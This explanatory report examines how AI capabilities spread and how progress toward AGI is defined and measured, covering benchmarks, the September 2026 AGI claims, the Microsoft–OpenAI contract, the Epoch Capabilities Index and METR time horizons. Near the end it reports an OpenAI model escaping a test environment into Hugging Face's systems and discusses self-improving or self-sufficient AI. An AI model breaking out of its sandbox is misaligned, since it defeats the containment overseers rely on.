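# Measuring How AI Capabilities Spread, and Which Indicators Track Progress After AGI

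## What it means for an AI capability to spread

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people use their minds for, such as writing, programming, proving theorems and reading medical scans. Most of the systems the public now uses, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then attempt almost any task someone can describe in words. A capability is something such a system can do when tested. Measuring how capabilities spread means asking how many kinds of work AI can do, how soon a new ability becomes cheap, who adopts it and what changes as a result.

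Public debate often reduces all of this to the question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly an AI as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though definitions conflict. Some forecasters also ask about superintelligence (ASI), an AI that outperforms people in virtually every domain. A single date would be very useful if most of the consequences followed promptly, but they may not, because there can be a long delay between an AI system being able to do something and that ability changing the world.

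### From capability to effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, divides the spread of an AI capability into three stages. Capability existence begins when the first system has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment begins when companies build the ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the ability measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. The second stage combines two events that can happen years apart, because a firm can release a product that few people use. If "deployment" means the release and "adoption" means the use, there are four stages: capability, deployment, adoption and effect.

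Contract drafting shows how different the links are. In September 2025, researchers at LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with human lawyers on 30 drafting tasks contributed by practising attorneys. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so 70% of the time and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%, a difference of one draft in 30. The human sample was also small. The researchers scored 450 outputs, or 15 per task, so if all 13 tools attempted every task, there were only about two human drafts for each. The result supports the claim that AI had reached the level of an experienced lawyer on junior to mid-level drafting, but it is weak evidence that AI had surpassed that level.

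Even this depends on being able to recognize a good contract. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) points out that a privacy clause can read well and still fail to distinguish the duties of the company that decides how to use personal data from those of the company that only processes it.

Deploying AI for legal drafting took a different kind of work from improving the drafting itself. The tools made for lawyers drafted no more reliably than the general ones, which were, if anything, slightly more reliable. But two-thirds of the legal tools worked inside Microsoft Word, where lawyers do most of their drafting, and some offered libraries of templates and standard clauses.

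*Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting*, beSpacific's summary of the same research, reports that 35% of lawyers use specialised legal AI tools. The survey had only 72 respondents, but their answers suggest that use depends on more than test scores. Just 6% required complete accuracy before using AI, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. When asked what would make them use it more, 35% chose easier checking of the output and 21% chose better accuracy.

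The last link would show up in clients' bills, the speed of deals, the number of junior lawyers that firms hire, or the number of disputes over faulty clauses. The drafting study measured none of these. It found that lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools a few seconds, but the time spent reviewing the tools' drafts has to be subtracted from that saving. As one company's general counsel told the researchers, "Every lawyer is responsible for reviewing the work product they produce." If the review takes ten minutes, the saving is about three, and whether that lowers the client's bill depends on how the firm charges.

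People disagree about how long the whole chain takes, partly because they confuse its links. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. These figures are compatible because the first covers the time from adoption to effect and the second covers the time from deployment to adoption. AI could move through one of these stages very quickly and the other slowly. Sarma and colleagues, who cite both figures, warn against simply assuming that AI will have the same lags as older technologies, because software reaches customers over the internet almost at once and a capable enough AI might help firms install it.

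Forecasts that seem contradictory can therefore both be right. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 are predicting different things. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap presumably reflects the time deployment takes. Some of it comes from how the questions were worded, since Sarma and colleagues count the gap among the framing effects that make such surveys hard to interpret.

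### Two senses of diffusion

"Diffusion" usually means the spread of a technology's use across people, firms, sectors and countries. Writers on AI often also use it for the spread of ability from one kind of task to another, as when a system that could only summarise contracts becomes able to draft them. The two processes need separate measurements.

AI ability spreads unevenly, which researchers call jaggedness. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, lists among AI's recent feats an OpenAI run that constructed a proof about how solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's systems also hold the top three places on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a test of ordinary legal work, but the best of them scores only 20.8%. The test gives AI agents (systems that work through a job in many steps, with tools) 120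 tasks from 24 practice areas, such as reading a target company's contracts before an acquisition and reporting on them. An agent gets credit only for work that meets every requirement and contains no fabrication that would materially mislead a reader. The comparison is a little unfair, because a proof has to succeed only once, but the legal score would still have been hard to predict from the mathematics.

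This unevenness also appears within single skills. In the 2025 drafting study, only the human lawyer extracted the parties' complete details from a screenshot, but every AI tool correctly reproduced a 10% penalty that one lawyer typed as 9%.

AI can become capable of a task before people use it for that task, and people can use it for tasks it cannot yet do well. Sarma and colleagues describe a future that worries some forecasters, in which capabilities advance quickly inside a few laboratories while the economy hardly changes, so outsiders see little until a developer releases something. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it.

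Use of AI can also keep spreading after its abilities stop improving. Genewein and colleagues use the term "Cognitive Industrialization" for a future in which today's abilities become so cheap and interchangeable that firms buy mental work as a commodity, whether or not the best models improve further. If those models did not improve, a chart of the best test scores would stay flat while use spread.

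### Terms of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets testers compare one system with another. A human baseline is the performance, or the working time, of people on the same tasks. It depends on who those people are and how long they work. For example, in-house lawyers with ten years' experience who spend 13 minutes on a draft provide a different baseline than a specialist who has an afternoon to write it.

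A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90%, became saturated in a few years. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Vals AI, a testing company, runs the legal benchmark with six tools for finding, reading and editing files and running commands, plus three skills for working with word-processing files, slides and spreadsheets. It warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, although both companies start from the same benchmark by the legal AI firm Harvey. The top system on Artificial Analysis's list, Astra for Law 6.2, has a built-in legal search index. GPT-6.2 Astra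 is not marked as having one and scores 15.0%. The index, rather than the model, may account for some of the gap between their scores.

The version of a benchmark matters just as much. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, the leading model passed 7.1% of tasks. The tasks, the judges and the scoring rule have all changed since then, so that score can't be compared directly with the later 20.8%. Artificial Analysis says that scores from its own two versions are not comparable either.

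A leading indicator moves before the change one wants to track, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. National productivity statistics are a lagging indicator. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which change is being tracked. A benchmark score may rise years before hiring falls, but still lag the ability itself if a laboratory had the model for months before anyone outside could test it.

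### Why one date is not enough

Whether steady progress looks sudden depends heavily on the scoring standard. The legal AI system that scores 20.8% under the all-or-nothing rule meets 94.4% of the individual requirements. If a task has *n* independent requirements and a system meets each with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With thirty requirements, a *p* of 0.90 gives about 4%, 0.944 gives about 18%, 0.97 gives about 40% and 0.99 gives about 74%. Thirty is illustrative, and real requirements are not independent, but the example shows that a nine-point gain in *p* can raise the chance of meeting every requirement by seventy points. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in 2023 that some apparently abrupt "emergent abilities" of language models turned into smooth curves once they replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure.

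The right scale depends on how the documents will be used. A firm whose lawyers check every document anyway may care most about the share of requirements met, while a client who plans to sign without reading needs the stricter figure.

Jaggedness makes a threshold even harder to set. Suppose a system exceeds people in 80% of domains. Sarma and colleagues point out that we can't tell from that figure alone whether AGI is near or far off, because that depends on how hard the remaining 20% turns out to be.

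Genewein and colleagues, whose study first appeared in June 2026, treat intelligence as a continuum. They place AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI far higher, where a system outperforms large organisations of human experts on virtually everything. Because current models already exceed people in many respects, the first AGI by this definition will be superhuman at many tasks when it appears. Some of the consequences will have begun years earlier, while others will be still to come. If progress keeps accelerating, they suggest, AI may bring "a series of transformative societal changes" rather than one transformative step, as it leads to breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology.

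This is a conditional conjecture. The DeepMind researchers say only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", and they allow that AGI may prove a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Most of them also work at a company that is trying to build AGI. But the case against a single step does not depend on how fast they expect progress to be. Each ability moves down the chain at its own pace, so even modest progress would bring many changes at different times.

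A serious objection to this emphasis on continuity is that if AI systems come to do most AI research, each generation could speed up the next, and years of progress might fit into months, possibly inside one laboratory before any product appears. The date when AI gained the particular ability to automate AI research would then matter a good deal, and someone waiting for "AGI" could miss it.

Which indicators to watch therefore depends on the decision to be made. Sarma and colleagues base security measures on capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not it is on sale. They would base labour policy on observed effects on jobs and wages, but they caution that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so preparation has to come before the effects.

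Choosing indicators gets harder past the supposed AGI threshold, because once two systems both beat the human baseline, that baseline cannot show which of them is better. Genewein and colleagues want continual benchmarking and monitoring, with a range of scenarios that forecasters keep revising, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond the human level. The question is which measurements of capability, cost, use and effect can show AI's progress along each link of the chain, and which of them will still work when people are no longer the standard of comparison.

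## Why no agreed test marks the arrival of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could rival the human brain and work almost anywhere a human mind would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. For a long time nobody needed an exact definition. Researchers used the term to contrast an imagined all-round machine with the "narrow" programs they could build, each of which did one thing, such as filtering spam.

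The AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like one object from far away. The best AI systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions of AGI but falling well short of others'. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Effects, internals and behaviour

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They think all three kinds fail, for different reasons.

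OpenAI's 2018 definition describes AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter enormously, but they object that no laboratory can test for them, because whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on the jobs as well as the AI. Medical researchers, for example, run experiments on people. If society never lets an AI do that on a large scale, the AI can't replace the researcher, however capable it is. The list of valuable work also changes. Once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines don't yet do, so "most" refers to a share of a total that keeps changing. With a definition based on effects, people might be able to confirm years later that AGI had arrived, but they couldn't tell at the time.

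Under definitions based on internals, a system is AGI if it understands cause and effect, reasons, and picks up new skills the way people do. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so researchers have relied on proxies such as the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Engineers then build systems that pass the proxy without the humanlike internals. Narayanan and Kapoor are interested in AI's impact, so they set these definitions aside. That is reasonable for their purpose, though it would not satisfy someone who wants to know whether an AI is conscious.

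Behavioural definitions are the most common, and in practice they rely on benchmark scores. For instance, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. However, developers work towards the exam and produce systems that do well on it but aren't much use elsewhere. This objection seems weaker than the other two because it is about bad tests, which testers can improve by keeping questions secret, changing their format and covering more abilities. The main attempts at a precise definition have taken this approach.

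### Attempts at a precise score

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that treats intelligence as continuous. It rates how well a system performs, in percentiles of human performance, separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers, so each system gets a position on a grid rather than a yes or no. The framework also describes a scale of autonomy.

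*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and reduces this to a single score. The score covers ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100% means AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results.

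| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

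The total rose by 30 points, and 19 of those came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed added nothing. GPT-5 scored zero on storage because it could not keep learning from experience and started each new conversation from scratch.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such weaknesses by relying on a model's strengths, using workarounds they call "capability contortions". A model that can hold an entire codebase in its working memory seems to remember the project, but this approach is expensive and fails on work that takes weeks. Web search can similarly make up for unreliable recall.

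The score is less exact than it looks. People grade the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different graders may reach different totals. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also concede that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it. In 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Their project website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so it gives no scores for the models that set off that autumn's arguments.

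Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, thought that earlier efforts covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their framework also has ten faculties, but the list is different. It treats attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition as separate faculties. Speed, which makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, is not a separate faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

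In their protocol, testers give the AI a wide set of unpublished tasks for each faculty. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They then calculate the percentage of those people the AI outperforms in each faculty. The resulting profile might lie below the human median in one faculty and above it in nine.

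Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Their example profiles are of hypothetical systems, and they say that existing benchmarks cannot yet support such profiling, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

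### How the scoring rule changes the date

A profile still needs a rule for turning ten scores into one verdict. Suppose a hypothetical system scores 90, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 40, 30 and 20 across ten domains, on a scale where 50 is a typical adult. Each score has been rising by ten points a year and will keep rising at that rate until it reaches 100.

| Rule for calling the system AGI | Today's reading | Verdict | Date of crossing |
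|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 in most domains | 7 of 10 | Pass | Two years ago |
| At least 50 on average | 64 | Pass | 17 months ago |
| At least 50 in every domain | Lowest score is 20 | Fail | Three years from now |

The three dates span five years, though nobody disagrees about the system itself. If all ten scores had been 64, the system would have passed all three rules on the same day. When every domain improves by *g* points a year, the average rule and the every-domain rule give dates (mean − minimum)/*g* years apart, which here is (64 − 20)/10, or 4.4 years. Jaggedness widens this gap and faster progress narrows it, so at 40 points a year the same uneven profile would give a gap of only 13 months.

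Real domains improve at different rates, which can make the problem worse. Memory storage scored zero in both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a straight line through those two points never reaches the pass mark. The rules also give different results for GPT-5's actual profile, though the split is slightly different from the one in the invented profile. With a pass mark of five out of ten, GPT-5 passes on average, falls one domain short of a majority, and fails the rule that requires a pass in every domain.

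Published definitions contain these rules, usually in a single word. Toner's list of definitions includes one from Google DeepMind that requires human-level ability at "most" cognitive tasks, and one from Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, that requires "all" the cognitive capabilities humans have. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a test of ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The invented system would fall one domain short of a bar of eight in ten. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain, so their definition follows the every-domain rule even though their headline figure is an average.

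"A Definition of AGI" argues for a strict test by comparing a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. A system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory and still be badly impaired. But the argument depends on whether anything can make up for the weak ability. One missing ability may make an AI fail if it has to do a whole job alone. If a colleague or a piece of software can cover the gap, the average is a better guide to how useful the system will be. Different jobs would then need different rules, and a general verdict would not much help any particular employer.

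### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the previous model might have crossed most people's threshold, that Astra might have, or that the next model might. He also said that OpenAI had expected a moment everyone would recognise, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

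Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived," as Revell (2026) reported on September 8 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang has a financial interest in the matter because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that AI companies would face enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI.

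The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It surveyed proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to the "coffee test" and an employment test, and found none that researchers generally accept.

Researchers disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who thinks it came years ago: "We got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow even though it is superhuman. Joscha Bach, one of the field's early advocates of AGI, thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would not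 need to read the entire internet first. A higher test score would not resolve their disagreement, because Bach's standard concerns how a system learns, and models much weaker than Astra already met Agüera y Arcas's standard.

The strongest evidence specific to Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% when ARC Prize used a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

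Those two figures also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. When both harnesses used maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second. At the third-highest setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the first. The maximum-effort runs cost about $17,000 in the second harness and $26,000 in the first.

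OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement and described the benchmark as saturated. Many news outlets, including TNW, then compared that figure with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. TNW later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had described the harness's effect on Sol's scores in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

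The right score depends on what counts as the system. People who play these games remember their reasoning between moves, which is a good reason to let the model keep its own. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should manage in the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

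Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the test consists of closed games with fixed rules. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

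### A contract that once depended on AGI

For some years, money depended on the definition of AGI. Under the partnership terms Microsoft (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft did not specify the panel's criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that the two companies had at one point thought of AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. The researchers reject this definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

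In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they amended the deal. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither AGI nor the panel appears in the announcement. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two statements, read the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

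This may show less than it seems to, because the companies renegotiated several things at once, including which cloud providers could sell OpenAI's products, and Microsoft's stated reasons were simplicity and predictability. Still, an accountant can check a date and a cap. With revenue depending on whether AGI had arrived, each company would also have had a reason to argue for the definition that suited it.

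### What the definition does to forecasts

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can depend more on the definition used than on a year of rapid progress. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. In a survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. The medians for the two definitions were 104 years apart in the earlier survey and 69 years apart in the later one.

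Such a large gap is odd, because machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Deployment time explains only part of it. Wording also matters, and Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a single definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming people at every task, and in another as doing most professions about as well as a typical person. The survey is too old to show what researchers expect now, but the gap is a reason to be wary of any forecast that dates "AGI" without defining it.

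Forecasting sites must define AGI by criteria that a referee can check to settle a bet, and these criteria tend to be narrower and easier to meet than the broader idea. The Metaculus community's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues think the narrow criteria probably make such dates earlier than those from surveys.

In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

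### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, and they contrast it with the Manhattan Project. A nuclear explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and using it had immediate consequences. They expect no particular level of AI ability to stand out in this way, and they expect the economic effects to come only with adoption, which they think will take decades. They conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI has no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

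In September 2026, prominent people looked at the same model and disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, was about to arrive or had arrived years before, which supports the claim about observability. The claim about consequences needs a small correction, since in 2025 a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have affected its payments to Microsoft. But that effect came from their contract, and the companies could remove it by rewriting the contract.

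A change can be important even if its boundary is blurred. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but drivers still need headlights after dark, and many traffic laws set a time for turning them on, such as half an hour after sunset. AGI could likewise be a real stage that AI is entering, even if it has no clear start, and conditions within it could differ from those outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also requires that no point in that stage brings sudden effects, and the difficulty of defining AGI is not evidence for that.

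Toner, who also wants to retire the term, thinks some specific milestones may matter a great deal. One is the full automation of AI research, which could lead to very rapid gains in ability. Another is AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses because displaced workers would have no other jobs to move to. Toner also lists self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need humans to supply its energy and chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Each milestone comes with a reason why things would change, so people can debate that reason and look for evidence that the milestone is near. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar list, which includes AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, and note that such systems could come before or after AGI.

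Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the more alarming items by separating capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do. People can withhold power from a system no matter how capable it is. This distinction is useful, but a capable enough system may be able to widen its own access. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI's AI had done "very creative things" to get out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenders of the distinction can fairly reply that the test environment was badly built, which was a human choice, and the interviewer pressed Brockman on that point. Even so, secure test environments become harder to build as models get better at breaking out.

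The two computer scientists doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, because data collection, computing power and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would all slow it down. But they write that they "could be wrong about this", that runaway self-improvement might produce some sudden effects even if adoption stayed slow, and that early warning systems for it are therefore important. This is hard to reconcile with their essay's subtitle, which denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The narrower claim that AGI is the wrong threshold to watch is more convincing. As they point out, AGI could exist while self-improvement was still far off, or the other way round. For example, a company whose models had taken over its AI research could truthfully report that it had not yet built AGI, because the models still scored badly on hearing and rhythm.

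## Putting models on a common scale of capability

Researchers can measure how far apart models are in capability instead of asking whether one has reached AGI. A single benchmark can't measure this for long, because models soon get nearly all of it right. A benchmark can also be so hard that it doesn't distinguish between weaker models. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

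Two scales avoid this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, statistically combines many benchmarks. The time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long people take to complete them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The statistical model behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each AI model one number for ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

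score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%. The slope is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty, so scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a smaller range of ability. Psychologists use similar equations to compare people who have taken different exams.

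The equation can link two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model has taken both. All slopes are 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not taken (predicted 2%) | −1 |
| Middle | 73% | 12% | 1 |
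| New | Not taken (predicted 95%) | 50% | 3 |

The middle model is one unit above the easy test and two units below the hard one, so the hard test is three units harder than the easy one. The old model is one unit below the easy test and the new model is level with the hard test, so the two models are four units apart.

With real data the links never agree perfectly, so a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with three or fewer benchmark results, because it would link the benchmarks only weakly.

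The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does halving all the abilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, at 0 and its slope at 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public version, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

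### Readings in late 2026

In its November 11, 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. A week later, it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, a rate of about 19 points a year.

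Small differences in score need more caution. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Epoch AI later listed Astra at 169. Epoch refits the whole dataset when new results come in, so a model's score can change with or without further tests of that model. The three-point revision was larger than Astra's original lead and equal to about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate.

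Using a single number also assumes that a model that is better overall is better at everything. Lee reported scores for GPT-6 Astra of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Ho and colleagues saw the same kind of specialisation in 2025, when Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

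Even so, Ho and colleagues could account for 81% of the variation in scores with a single capability number, on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger worry. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence without adding information. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on those and nearly all the data came from the flat bottom of the curve.

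### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale is measured in hours of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task, because √(1 × 4) = 2. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

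These people generally get the same instructions as the AI and start with no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

The AI makes six attempts at each task. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January contains 228 tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

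P(success) = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which its predicted chance of success is 50%), and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from AI models' scores.

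The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*) must equal ln 4. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its *β* is about 0.6, which gives a multiplier of roughly 0.1 and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. If the curve were steeper, with *β* = 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. With this model, someone who needs the work to be right four times out of five should consider tasks roughly a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

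People often misread that headline figure as the time an AI can work on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent much less. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of succeeding at each task near its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

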